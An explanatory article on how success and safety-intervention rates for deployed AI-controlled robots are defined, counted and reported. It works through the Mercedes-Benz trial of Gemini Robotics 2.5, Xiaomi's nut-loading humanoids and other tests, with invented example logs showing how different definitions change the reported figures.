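# Task success and safety-intervention rates for deployed robots: how they are measured and why they may not hold at another site

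## What the figures are and who relies on them

A task success rate is the share of a robot's attempts at a task that succeed. A safety-intervention rate is the number of times a person or an automatic protective system stopped or overrode the robot to prevent harm, divided by an amount of work, such as hours. Companies that put AI-controlled robots into factories, warehouses and homes publish these rates, often as a single headline number such as "96% task success" or "zero interventions per shift".

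*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new robot-control model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 10 November 2026. The result that drew most attention was a figure of 96% from two car plants.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The robot was Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, and it worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技, reports that it picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers, a job car makers call kitting. The brackets lay in the bins at random, according to Abel's *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), so the robot couldn't just repeat a stored movement. It had to find each bracket and work out how to grasp it.

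Two AI models shared the work. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. It is a vision-language-action model, a type of policy (a learned program that controls a robot's movements) that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions in ordinary language into motor commands. Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning") kept track of the workflow. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the same division of labour in the previous generation, in which the reasoning model plans the steps, passes them to the vision-language-action model and follows progress until the task is done. The 96% therefore applies to the two models working together on this robot, and does not show how either would perform alone.

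DeepMind published little else about the trial. It did not disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line moved, according to 凤凰网科技 and 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. More than two weeks after the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web host's blog, reported finding no public protocol or independent measurement. The press accounts do not define a failed attempt either. 凤凰网科技 describes the robot as working autonomously, but this does not establish whether anyone picked up dropped brackets or restarted the robot after an error. The 96% figure also covers two plants together. If Apollo 2 made the same number of attempts at each, its success rate could have been 96% at both, or 100% at one and 92% at the other.

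According to 宋, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of post-training (further training of a general model, here for a particular job) and then fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes line. The partners had apparently measured the robot somewhere else first, and it did better there. The reports omit the earlier rate, the size of the drop, and whether the training data came from the two plants. The source of the data matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to repeat the result at a third plant.

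Every company involved gains from a good result. DeepMind supplied the models and Apptronik the robot. Mercedes-Benz is the customer, but it also took a stake in Apptronik worth low double-digit millions of euros, according to Silicon UK's *Mercedes-Benz Trials Humanoid Robots From Apptronik*. These interests are a reason to want the details behind the 96% figure, though not a reason to think it false.

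### Numerator, denominator and conditions

Every rate has a numerator, a denominator and a set of conditions. A task success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts that someone chose to count. The conditions are everything else about those attempts, such as the objects, the lighting, the robot's hands and the people standing by. DeepMind gave the rate without either count. A rate of 96% could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or from 4,800 in 5,000.

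A success rate can mean very different things depending on the unit counted. Suppose that a kit has ten brackets (an invented number, since the reports give none) and that errors are independent. If 96% is the rate per bracket, the robot fills a whole kit without error about 66% of the time (0.96^10). If 96% is the rate per kit, the robot handles roughly 99.6% of single brackets correctly. A plant manager might accept the second robot and send back the first, even though both would be reported as 96% successful.

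Rates are often given per trial or per cycle. A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state to success, failure or a time limit. A cycle is one repetition of a task in continuous production work. Someone restores the starting state before each trial, but in production the robot begins each cycle with whatever the last one left behind, such as a bracket wedged in the corner of the bin. The same robot can therefore have different rates per trial and per cycle on the same task. The accounts of the Mercedes trial do not make clear which unit DeepMind used.

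A person or an automated system must also determine what counts toward the numerator. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that detects success and failure from raw video, including failures partway through a task. The reports also omit who or what scored the brackets at Kecskemét and Sindelfingen.

Success rates depend heavily on the conditions, as results for the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, show. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects DeepMind's own numbers for the Apollo robot. With one type of hand, Apollo succeeded in 76.3% of attempts at picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With another, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and screwed one in 36% of the time. A success rate for Apollo is therefore meaningless without the task, and even naming the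 task may not be enough. The same list gives Gemini Robotics 2 a rate of 32% on a dustpan task. Just over three months later, DeepMind reported a rise from 0% to 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The 0% baseline may have been a different model, or the robot or set-up may have changed, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell.

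That 52% comes from a part of the November announcement that is easy to confuse with the factory result. DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and pipetting liquid. It led with relative gains for these tasks, reporting success rates 30% to 100% above the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Relative gains don't show the success rates themselves, since a rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 45% to 90% are both gains of 100%. 智东西 gives the success rates for a few tasks. Closing a toolbox lid went from 0% to 93%, and taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table went from 29% to 75%. The relative gain for the mug task is about 159%, well above the published range, so the range probably describes averages over groups of tasks.

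The factory figure is higher than any of these, but the partners had picked a single job for the factory and trained for it for weeks. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that factories are easier than laboratories.

### Laboratory test, proof of concept, deployment

A site is the place where a robot works, including its layout, objects, people, network and supervision. How much of a real site a test includes depends on the test's stage. In a laboratory test, the developer chooses the objects and starting positions and can repeat an attempt any number of times. A proof of concept tests whether the robot can do the job at all in a real workplace, usually for a limited time and with engineers close by. In routine deployment, the robot does the job day after day, the plant's own staff look after it, and the business depends on its output.

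Mercedes-Benz has been exploring and testing humanoid robots for more than two and a half years. In March 2024 the company was "exploring potential use cases" for Apollo, according to a joint announcement quoted in Axios's *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024). Van der Hoeven's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoid Robots in Berlin* reports that by 2025 the company was piloting the robot at its Digital Factory Campus in Berlin. In WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul*, Joerg Burzer, the board member for production, said "we're training tasks away from the workforce". The 2026 trial was a real step forward because it took place on working lines, but it was still a proof of concept.

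Press headlines have consistently overstated how far the robots are in use, and "deployed" in a press report may mean only that a robot was brought into the building. Two of the titles just mentioned describe humanoids "joining" an assembly line and Mercedes "deploying" them, but the articles are about exploration and a pilot. Coverage of the 2026 trial had the same problem. Simões (2026) is titled *Robôs da Google já trabalham nas fábricas da Mercedes-Benz* (Portuguese for "Google's robots already work in Mercedes-Benz factories"). Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), from a French site that publishes machine-written summaries, merges the factory trial with the laboratory tests. It reports 96% success in a factory trial "on 200 tasks", although the factory trial had only one task. Even a careful trade report, Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot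 “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), states that DeepMind "deployed" the robots on the lines before mentioning that the project is in its proof-of-concept phase.

Remote operation, or teleoperation, also makes the figures harder to interpret. A person at a distance moves the robot through a controller or similar device. *Apptronik Apollo targets repetitive warehousing*, from the investment research firm Sacra, says that Mercedes staff used teleoperation in Berlin to teach Apollo its tasks, and that remote operators can also take over in unusual cases that the robot cannot yet handle. Teaching the robot before a test does not affect the count. But if a remote operator frees a stuck bracket during the test and the attempt still counts as a success, the rate describes the robot and the person together.

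### Who uses the figures, and for what

The manager of another car plant, for example, might want to know whether buying the robot will pay for itself. Suppose the line needs one bracket a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. At a 96% success rate per bracket, about 19 attempts fail. If a worker nearby can fix each one in 20 seconds, the failures take about six minutes of labour. If each one stops the line for two minutes, the plant loses 38 minutes of production. The success rate is the same in both cases, so the buyer's decision depends on what happens after a failure. Abel writes that human workers do this job practically without error and that a 4% failure rate matters on a car line. That sounds right, though the article cites no measurement of the human error rate, which a buyer would also want. A buyer with a different robot has another problem, because Google DeepMind's *Responsibly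 advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company has not tested its models on every make or model of robot.

The person who works next to the robot must decide how close to stand and how far to trust it. A task success rate is almost useless for this, because leaving a bracket in the bin and flinging it across the aisle each count as one failure. The co-worker needs a count of safety interventions that is separate from assistance, where a person helps the robot finish or restart a task when no harm threatens. The co-worker also needs the exposure, which is the amount of work the count covers. Without it, zero interventions in one shift can't be distinguished from zero in a thousand shifts. Google DeepMind's models can detect when people enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop in response, but the company calls this "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

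The November announcement included a safety figure of 99.5%, which a worker could easily mistake for a measure of how rarely a robot arm hits someone. As 凤凰网科技 points out, the figure is for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, and measures how well that model resists harmful requests disguised as normal ones.

A householder deciding whether to leave a robot alone in the kitchen has less information. DeepMind has released Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to partner companies, so nobody can buy it for the home yet, but many of its laboratory tests involve household chores. With the previous model, Apollo tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a task with a ziplock bag in 40%, according to Humanoid Guide's list. Those rates come from DeepMind's own set-up and may not hold in a home, which has different bags and clutter, perhaps a toddler, and no engineer. The householder would also want to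 know whether a remote operator helped the robot achieve the advertised rate, because that operator may be looking into the house through the robot's cameras.

Regulators use these figures to decide whether a product may go on sale, what safeguards a workplace needs and when a run of accidents requires action. They have to compare manufacturers and combine events from many sites, so they depend more than anyone else on shared definitions and published denominators. They cannot combine percentages from different sites without knowing the number of trials behind each one.

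All of these decisions depend on what a reader can conclude from a figure, either about the site where the company measured it or about another site. For a production manager at Sindelfingen, conclusions about the site where it was measured are enough. Abel imagines a car plant in Córdoba, Argentina, that has to compete with Kecskemét. Its manager needs to know how far a rate from a Hungarian line applies in Córdoba, where the brackets, bins and people are different.

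## What counts as task success

The manager in Córdoba can't judge whether a rate will carry over without knowing how the people who measured it defined success. Two teams can watch the same robot do the same work and honestly report rates twenty percentage points apart because they define success differently. That definition depends on several choices, few of which have been explained by the companies behind the best-known factory figures.

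### The choices behind a definition

A tester can also count single grasps instead of brackets or kits. If a robot picks up each of 100 parts on its second grasp, its success rate is 50% per grasp and 100% per part. A developer tuning a gripper wants the rate per grasp, while a plant manager wants the rate per part.

The gap between those rates comes from retries. Some testers end a trial at the first dropped part, while others let the robot continue until it finishes or time runs out. Allowing retries usually makes sense for production, where the number of grasps per part matters little. But the time limit then matters a lot, because without one a robot that takes ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes ten seconds. On a moving line, the robot has to finish before the next car arrives, whereas a laboratory tester has to choose a limit.

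Tolerance is how far a result may fall short of perfect and still count as a success. It is easy to judge whether a bracket is in the right container, but harder to judge whether laundry is folded well enough. In DeepMind's laboratory tests, according to 智东西, Gemini Robotics 2.5 untied a ribbon bow in 70% of attempts and folded trousers in 40%. A stricter judge would probably give a lower figure for the trousers but the same one for the bow, since a bow is either untied or not. Testers can also overlook damage. A scratched panel may fit perfectly in its slot, and nobody may notice the scratch until a customer complains.

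If a worker straightens a part and the robot then finishes the task, the tester can count the cycle as a success, count it as a failure or remove it from the log. Counting assisted cycles as successes can raise any robot's success rate to 100% if a technician helps often enough. Removing them also inflates the rate, because people step in when the robot is in trouble, and it would have failed most of those cycles without help.

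The scorer may be an engineer on the project, an inspector further down the line or software. Google reports that its reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds a given moment in a video with 91.3% accuracy and is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That precision would help in timing a cycle, but it doesn't establish how well the model separates successes from failures, and small errors in that judgment distort a high success rate. Suppose a scorer misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. A robot with a true success rate of 96% then gets a reported rate of 91.4%, because in every hundred attempts the scorer counts 4.8 successes as failures and only 0.2 failures as successes. If the scorer instead recognizes every success but misses half of all failures, a true rate of 92% is reported as 96%. Missed failures are a particular risk when the same model judges both whether the robot should try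 again and whether the cycle succeeded. If the model can't detect a certain kind of failure, the robot won't correct it and the log won't include it.

### One log, three rates

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A robot puts trim panels into a rack, one per cycle, with a limit of 60 seconds. After 100 cycles the log looks like this:

| What happened | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Robot placed the panel at the first try, in time | 79 |
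| Robot dropped or missed the panel, tried again and finished in time | 12 |
| Robot tried again and finished after the limit | 3 |
| Worker straightened the panel, then the robot finished | 3 |
| Robot placed the panel in time but scratched it | 1 |
| Robot never got the panel into the rack | 2 |

If success means the panel ends up in its slot, the rate is 98%. If the robot must also finish in time, without help or damage, the rate is 91%. If it must do all of that on the first try, the rate is 79%.

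Each definition suits a different purpose. The 98% is a fair measure of how full the rack is at the end of the run, though it includes three panels that a worker helped with. The line manager needs the 91%, because each of the remaining 9% of cycles takes someone's time or wastes material. An engineer comparing two grippers might prefer the 79%, because retries hide the difference between a good grip and a poor one. Depending on the definition, the same data give a failure rate anywhere from 2% to 21%, and that rate determines how many people have to stand by.

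The success rate also depends on which cycles the tester counts. If the tester excludes the three cycles with human help, the line manager's figure becomes 91 out of 97, or 94%.

### How success compounds

The kit of ten brackets was one case of a general rule: a rate per step makes a long job look easier than it is. Suppose that each of n steps succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failed step ruins the job. Then:

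P(job succeeds) = p^n

If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and steps fail independently, it will finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time (0.99^10) and a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. To finish the ten-step job 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% on every step, which means failing at each step one-tenth as often.

The chance of finishing a job that needs every step is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on through the last step. This product simplifies to p^n only if all those chances equal p and the robot cannot retry a failed step.

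Recovery from errors is the most important exception. Suppose the robot notices and can undo a share r of its failures, and then retries the step once with the same chance of success, p. The success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r × p. A weak robot that completes each step 90% of the time, with no recovery, finishes a ten-step job 35% of the time. If it can recover from half of its failures, the rate per step rises to 94.5% and it finishes 57% of jobs. If it can recover from all of them, the rate per step rises to 99% and it finishes 90% of jobs, even though its first attempts are no better than before. This gain helps explain why developers put so much work into detecting failures.

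However, the calculation overstates how much retries help. A retry can't undo a snapped clip. It may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt, for example because the camera can't make out a shiny bracket under the same light. Each retry also takes seconds that a line with a fixed pace may not have.

The formula is also inaccurate when failures share a cause, and it sometimes underestimates the rate per job. Suppose parts jam in one bin out of ten, so the robot fails all ten steps with that bin but succeeds at every step with the other nine. Its success rate is 90% per step and also 90% per job, because the failures all fall on the same job. But a developer who tests each step separately, from a tidy start, and multiplies the results will tend to overestimate the rate per job, because in a real job a slightly crooked grasp can pass unnoticed until the robot tries to insert the part.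 The only good way to measure the rate per job is to run the whole job and count the successes.

### Xiaomi's nut-loading station

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and electric-car maker, has published more about its factory robots than DeepMind did about its 96%. In March, its founder, Lei Jun, said that two humanoid robots had worked on the line for three hours without a break, at a station for self-tapping nuts (nuts that cut their own thread) (Internet Info Agency, 2026). He said they achieved a 90.2% success rate in "bilateral installation" and met the line's cycle time, which can be as short as 76 seconds. According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*, the rate was for simultaneous installation on both sides of the workstation, so a cycle in which only one side succeeded presumably counted as a failure.

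These figures allow an estimate of how many cycles failed. At 76 seconds a cycle, the fastest pace, three hours of continuous running leaves room for 142 cycles, though the real number may be lower. It was probably not exactly 142, because 128 successes would round to 90.1% and 129 to 90.8%, and no count gives 90.2%. Both 129 successes in 143 cycles and 120 in 133 round to 90.2%, and 143 cycles would take only about a minute over three hours. If the line ran near full pace, 13 or 14 cycles failed, or about one every 13 or 14 minutes.

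The success rate for a single side depends on how often both sides failed together. If the two sides failed equally often and independently, each succeeded about 95% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.902. If every failure had a cause that spoiled both sides, such as a badly placed casting, each side's rate was only 90.2%. If the two sides never failed together, the rate was 95.1%. Xiaomi could have reported close to 95% for the same three hours' work by counting each side separately, but it chose the stricter measure, which counts a success only when both sides succeed.

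Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, gave a less precise figure. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports him saying that two robots completed about 90% of their assigned work, which included installing nuts and moving materials. That share covers several tasks, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a both-sides rate at one station, though Lu may simply have been rounding Lei's number for an interview. He also called the robots "more like the interns", which suggests that people were supervising them, and the article says Xiaomi had not disclosed how often operators stepped in.

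In July, after four more months of work, Xiaomi raised the figure to 98%. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the robot was then one percentage point behind human workers, which puts the workers at 99%. According to 辛's *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单* (2026), the new rate again covers both sides together, so each side now succeeds about 99% of the time if the two are independent.

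An eight-hour shift at 76 seconds a cycle has about 379 cycles. About 37 of them would fail at the March rate, seven or eight at the July rate, and about four at the workers' rate. The robot cut its failures by roughly four-fifths between March and July, but the remaining one-point gap in success rate means it still fails about twice as often as a person.

Even that comparison may not measure the same thing on both sides. 辛 gives a success rate (成功率) for the robot but a pass rate (合格率) for the workers. A pass rate normally means the share of finished work that meets the standard, so if a worker drops a nut, picks it up and fits it properly, the work still passes. The figures understate how close the robot is to human performance if Xiaomi counts a similar fumble by the robot as a failure, and overstate it if engineers corrected some of the robot's work before anyone scored it.

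Fumbles probably aren't counted as failures, because the robot is designed to recover from them. 辛 describes a control strategy for failed insertions in which the robot senses the resistance, adjusts its posture and keeps trying, where an ordinary industrial robot would repeat a stored movement. Some of the rise from 90.2% to 98% may therefore come from better recovery, with first attempts improving by less than the overall rise.

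Christa, in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, notes that Xiaomi has not made clear how many cycles the 98% covers, what counted as an error, or how it treated rework and human intervention, and that no independent review exists. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* says the cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy and number of parts are also unclear. The cycle time matters most for the comparison with March. Xiaomi gave a pace and a duration for the 90.2% but not for the 98%. If the robots had 90 seconds per cycle in July, the extra time for retries could account for part of the improvement.

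The March and July figures may also come from different robots. Xiaomi did not name the robot in its July update. In August it unveiled a new-generation humanoid that had already spent about four months training in the car factory, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026).

Xiaomi also reported a 90% success rate for each of two new jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins for return. The bin job takes two robots, one to set the bin down and one to fold it. If success requires both to do their part, and they fail independently and equally often, each succeeds about 95% of the time. For the panels, which bend and are harder to grip than rigid parts, the company released a 15-minute uncut video. At 76 seconds a panel, the video would show about a dozen cycles, which is good evidence that the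 robot can do the work but very weak evidence for a 90% success rate.

### Binary scores and partial credit

TechRepublic also asked whether Xiaomi's 90% included cycles that the robots only partly completed. Many laboratories give credit for these. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that earlier model's results as a "progress score", in which a partly completed attempt can earn a fraction between zero and one. The model scored 0.83 on tasks and settings like those in its training data and 0.54 on tests of action generalization, which require movements it had not learned.

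Readers can easily mistake an average progress score of 0.54 for a 54% success rate. The same score could come from a robot that completed 54% of its attempts and made no progress on the others, or from one that got about halfway every time and completed none. If a completed attempt scores one and no attempt scores below zero, the success rate can't be higher than the average progress score, and it may be far lower.

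Partial credit is most useful when robots mostly fail. 智东西 reports a 0% success rate for the earlier baseline on untying the bow, folding the trousers and hanging up a cardigan. Those zeros don't distinguish a robot that got the cardigan onto the hanger but let it slip off from one that never picked it up. A developer needs to know which happened because the remedies are different. Partial credit also provides more information per trial, which matters when each trial takes minutes of a technician's time.

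Partial credit requires someone to decide what each stage is worth, and the choice is largely arbitrary. For example, a test in which a robot must put a mug in a dishwasher might give a quarter of the credit each for reaching the mug, lifting it, placing it in the rack and closing the door. One robot always lifts the mug and then drops it on the floor. Another finishes the job half the time and otherwise doesn't move. Both score 0.5, but the second is more useful because the first never finishes the job. A developer can also raise a robot's score by improving its performance on the easy early stages, even if it completes no more jobs than before.

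A binary score avoids these problems. It needs a definition of success but no weights, and two scorers who agree on the definition will usually agree on the result. It also matches what a buyer pays for, which is a completed task. A worker still has to finish a half-filled kit, and finding out what is missing may take longer than filling the kit from scratch. The binary rate should therefore be the main figure in any claim about a robot in use. Developers can also publish the share of attempts that reached each stage, so that readers can choose their own weights.

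### Safe success

Neither kind of score reflects how the robot behaved while doing the task. A robot that swings a bracket past a worker's face still completes its task if it drops the bracket into the right container. Safe success is a stricter measure that counts a completed task as a failure if the robot broke a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from people, a maximum speed when someone is near, or a maximum force on contact. Testers have to set the limit in advance, because afterwards they may be tempted to excuse a near miss.

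Take another invented set of 100 attempts, this time with people nearby:

| | Robot stayed within the limits | Robot broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the task | 80 | 10 |
| Robot did not complete the task | 7 | 3 |

The task success rate is 90% and the safe success rate is 80%. The robot broke a limit in 13% of attempts, which can't be calculated from the other two rates because three of those attempts also failed at the task. The safe success rate alone is also not enough for someone working beside the robot to judge its safety, because the rate is zero both for a robot that never moves and for one that finishes every task but hits someone each time.

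DeepMind used a measure of this kind in the November announcement. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a mechanism that steers the robot's movements away from physical hazards while it works. According to 智东西, this mechanism raised the success rate for completing tasks safely by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The article does not give the rates before or after, define "safely", or specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

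The gains still allow a rough calculation if each compares one overall rate with another. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the rate near people without the mechanism was at most 70% if the 43% is a relative gain (70% × 1.43 is about 100%), and at most 57% if it is a gain in percentage points. For obstacles, the limits are 75% and 67%. On either reading, without the mechanism the robot failed to finish safely in at least 30% of attempts near people and about 25% near obstacles, though some of those failures may have been harmless stalls. With the mechanism, the success rate near people could be anything from 43% to 100% if the gain is in percentage points, and could be even lower if it is relative.

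It is also hard to score a robot that stops for a good reason, as Google DeepMind's models should when someone walks into their working area. If the person stays until time runs out, the robot fails its task even though it did what its designers wanted. A tester could pause the clock, which is fairer, as long as the log also records the length of the pause, because the plant loses that time either way. Counting such stops as failures gives developers a reason to make the robot slower to stop, since that could improve its success rate. Measuring safe success only partly removes this incentive, because a robot that keeps working and happens to break no limit still scores better than one that stops at once.

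## What counts as a safety intervention

When a robot stops for a passer-by, the stop can lower its published success rate and raise its published intervention rate. Companies count very different events as interventions. They may count both a worker pressing the emergency stop because an arm is swinging towards a colleague's head and a worker restarting a robot that has frozen in front of an empty bin, although only the first prevents an injury.

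### Ways to interrupt a robot

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, and the robot stays halted until someone resets it by hand. In an automatic protective stop, the control system halts the robot when a laser scanner detects someone in its working area or a sensor measures too much force. ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for both, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. It also covers the normal stop, which ends ordinary work and should not count toward an intervention rate. European machinery law adds an operational stop, which halts a machine for production reasons while its motors keep their power. A table in *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, links the operational stop and the emergency stop to different clauses. A log entry that records only "stop" could refer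 to any of these four types.

Some protective stops end by themselves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes a monitored stop in which the robot stands still while an operator is present and may then resume automatically under defined conditions. A robot beside a busy aisle could stop this way hundreds of times in a shift without anyone touching it.

In a takeover, a person steers the robot instead of just stopping it. Someone on site can do this with a handheld controller and can also pick up whatever the robot dropped. A remote operator has only the robot's own cameras and arms, and the connection adds a delay. According to *Physical AI*, the robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin. An arm moving at one metre per second would travel half a metre during a half-second delay, so a remote operator is a poor defence against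 a collision and is mostly useful for getting a robot unstuck.

A robot can also request help. The survey describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that calls a person when the situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail. It estimates the risk of task failure, not of physical harm, so it can't replace a protective stop. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a nursing-assistant robot that assigned each failure to either a remote operator at a screen or a local one wearing an augmented-reality headset. The researchers timed each failure from the robot's report until someone resolved it, which excludes any time the robot was having difficulty before it reported the failure.

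The last kind of interruption is a reset after a stall, in which the robot has stopped making progress and a person restarts it or puts the parts back where they belong.

### Safety or assistance

What separates a safety intervention from assistance is whether harm threatened when the person or system acted. The type of interruption is only a rough guide:

| Event | Usual classification |
|---|---|
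| Emergency stop | Safety intervention |
| Automatic protective stop | Safety intervention |
| Takeover by a person on site | Either |
| Remote takeover | Usually assistance |
| Robot's request for help | Assistance |
| Reset after a stall | Assistance |

Most rows have exceptions. A worker may press the emergency stop because it is the nearest button when a robot gets stuck. If nobody and nothing was at risk, the stop counts as assistance. A protective stop triggered by someone walking through the scanner's field is a safety intervention under the definition, even though the robot did nothing wrong. The number of such stops depends on foot traffic and on how wide the engineers made the protected zone, so a site should list them separately from stops caused by the robot's own unsafe behavior.

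"Harm" also needs a definition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, includes damage to objects and task states from which the robot can't recover. Under that definition, a worker who picks up a spilled box of screws may have made a safety intervention. This broad definition suits a review of research methods, but someone who works beside the robot needs a separate count for threats to people.

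A supervisor's stop is harder to classify when the robot would have stopped itself. Suppose a supervisor presses the stop button as a robot arm approaches a colleague, half a second before the scanner would have halted it. This counts as a safety intervention, even though it proved unnecessary, because the colleague was at risk and the supervisor couldn't be sure the scanner would work. If the supervisor had been slower, the scanner would have stopped the arm. The total number of safety interventions would be the same, but a company that publishes only human interventions would report one fewer.

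Automatic monitors can be quicker than people. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor using a policy's internal signals caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. It also raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. These were task failures that endangered no one, but the three misses are a good reason not to tell supervisors to wait for an alarm before intervening.

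Assisting a robot can also endanger the worker, who may be closer to the arm while freeing a jammed part than at any other time in the shift. The number of resets therefore matters for safety, even if none of them counts as a safety intervention.

Much of what people do when they supervise robots is probably assistance. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 runs in all, and scored each of the robot's actions against the best available one. The robot's actions were about as good just before people stepped in as at other times, but progress had levelled off or reversed over the preceding steps. A simulated robot can't hurt anyone, so the participants had little reason to step in except slow progress. Robot-learning papers often report "intervention rates" from sessions like these, and such rates contain almost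 no information about danger.

### How to measure interventions

Kim and colleagues give a general formula for the share of time under intervention:

ρ_int = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/T) × Σₜ 1[mₜ = 1]

N is the number of runs, T is the number of time steps in a run, and mₜ equals 1 when an intervention is active. The term 1[mₜ = 1] is one at those steps and zero at others. ρ_int is therefore the share of time steps under intervention in each run, averaged over the runs. Both stopping and requesting help count as interventions, so a tester who wants to separate safety from assistance has to calculate ρ_int separately for each.

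How the share is averaged matters when runs differ in length. If a person controls the robot for half of a one-minute run and for none of a 59-minute run, the average over the two runs is 25%, but the share of the pooled time is only 0.8%. *I3L* (2026), a paper on teaching mobile robots through corrections, uses averages over runs for some results and pooled time for others. It also counts each switch from robot control to human control as one takeover, however long the person stays in control.

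Other common measures use that count. Dividing it by hours or cycles gives interventions per hour or per cycle, and dividing operating time by it gives the mean time between interventions, or MTBI. Two invented ten-hour shifts of 400 cycles each show how far the measures can disagree:

| | Four stops of 30 seconds | One takeover of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | 0.4 | 0.1 |
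| Interventions per 100 cycles | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean time between interventions | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Share of time under intervention | 0.3% | 3.3% |

The shift with one takeover is four times better on the first three measures and ten times worse on the last. A company could truthfully publish whichever figure makes its robot look better. The count is usually more informative for safety interventions, since a half-second stop can prevent a broken arm. For assistance, the duration shows how much human labour the robot requires.

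### An hour without a tidy start

*Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, proposes testing robots on an hour of continuous cycles instead of single trials. It counts an intervention when the robot fails to finish a cycle within the time limit (a timeout) or when the operator ends the attempt because the robot needs outside help to recover, for instance after an emergency stop (an abort). The mean time between interventions (MTBI) is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions.

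Tommoro's humanoid took objects from two bins and dropped them into boxes on a moving conveyor. It completed 124 tasks in the hour, with an MTBI of 137.4 seconds and a success rate of 82.7%. With π0.5, a publicly available policy that Tommoro fine-tuned in the standard way, the robot completed 19 tasks, with an MTBI of 46.1 seconds and a success rate of 19.6%.

An MTBI of 137.4 seconds means about 26 interventions in an hour. With the 124 completed tasks, that makes 150 attempts and a success rate of 82.7%. Every failed attempt therefore seems to have counted as one intervention, so the MTBI follows from the robot's pace and success rate and can't be read as a measure of danger. The paper marks timeouts and aborts separately on a timeline of each run, but the MTBI combines them, and even an abort doesn't necessarily mean there was a risk of harm.

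The MTBI also penalizes speed. In simulation, Tommoro trained one version of its policy on sped-up demonstrations, which raised output from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour. The success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, so a smaller share of attempts needed an intervention. But the MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the faster robot made more attempts and failed more often each hour. Interventions per cycle is therefore the more useful measure for a buyer who pays for finished work, while interventions per hour matters more to a supervisor who has to respond to each one.

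The protocol is still easier for the robot than a real shift. After each intervention, the operator resets the robot and its surroundings. After five interventions in a row, someone shuffles the objects in the bins. Someone also refills the bins if they are less than 10% full and the robot has failed three times in a row. Tommoro publishes these rules, so a plant manager can judge whether anyone on the line would do the same.

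### Legged robots in the forest

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of interventions in the field. The researchers sent a four-legged robot called ANYmal on 16 missions to map trees in forests in Finland, Britain and Switzerland between May 2023 and July 2024. A safety operator followed with a remote control, ready to prevent collisions and steer the robot out of dead ends. Because commands came in bursts and operators varied in how they reacted, the researchers merged all commands within ten seconds into one intervention, so the count depends on the length of that window.

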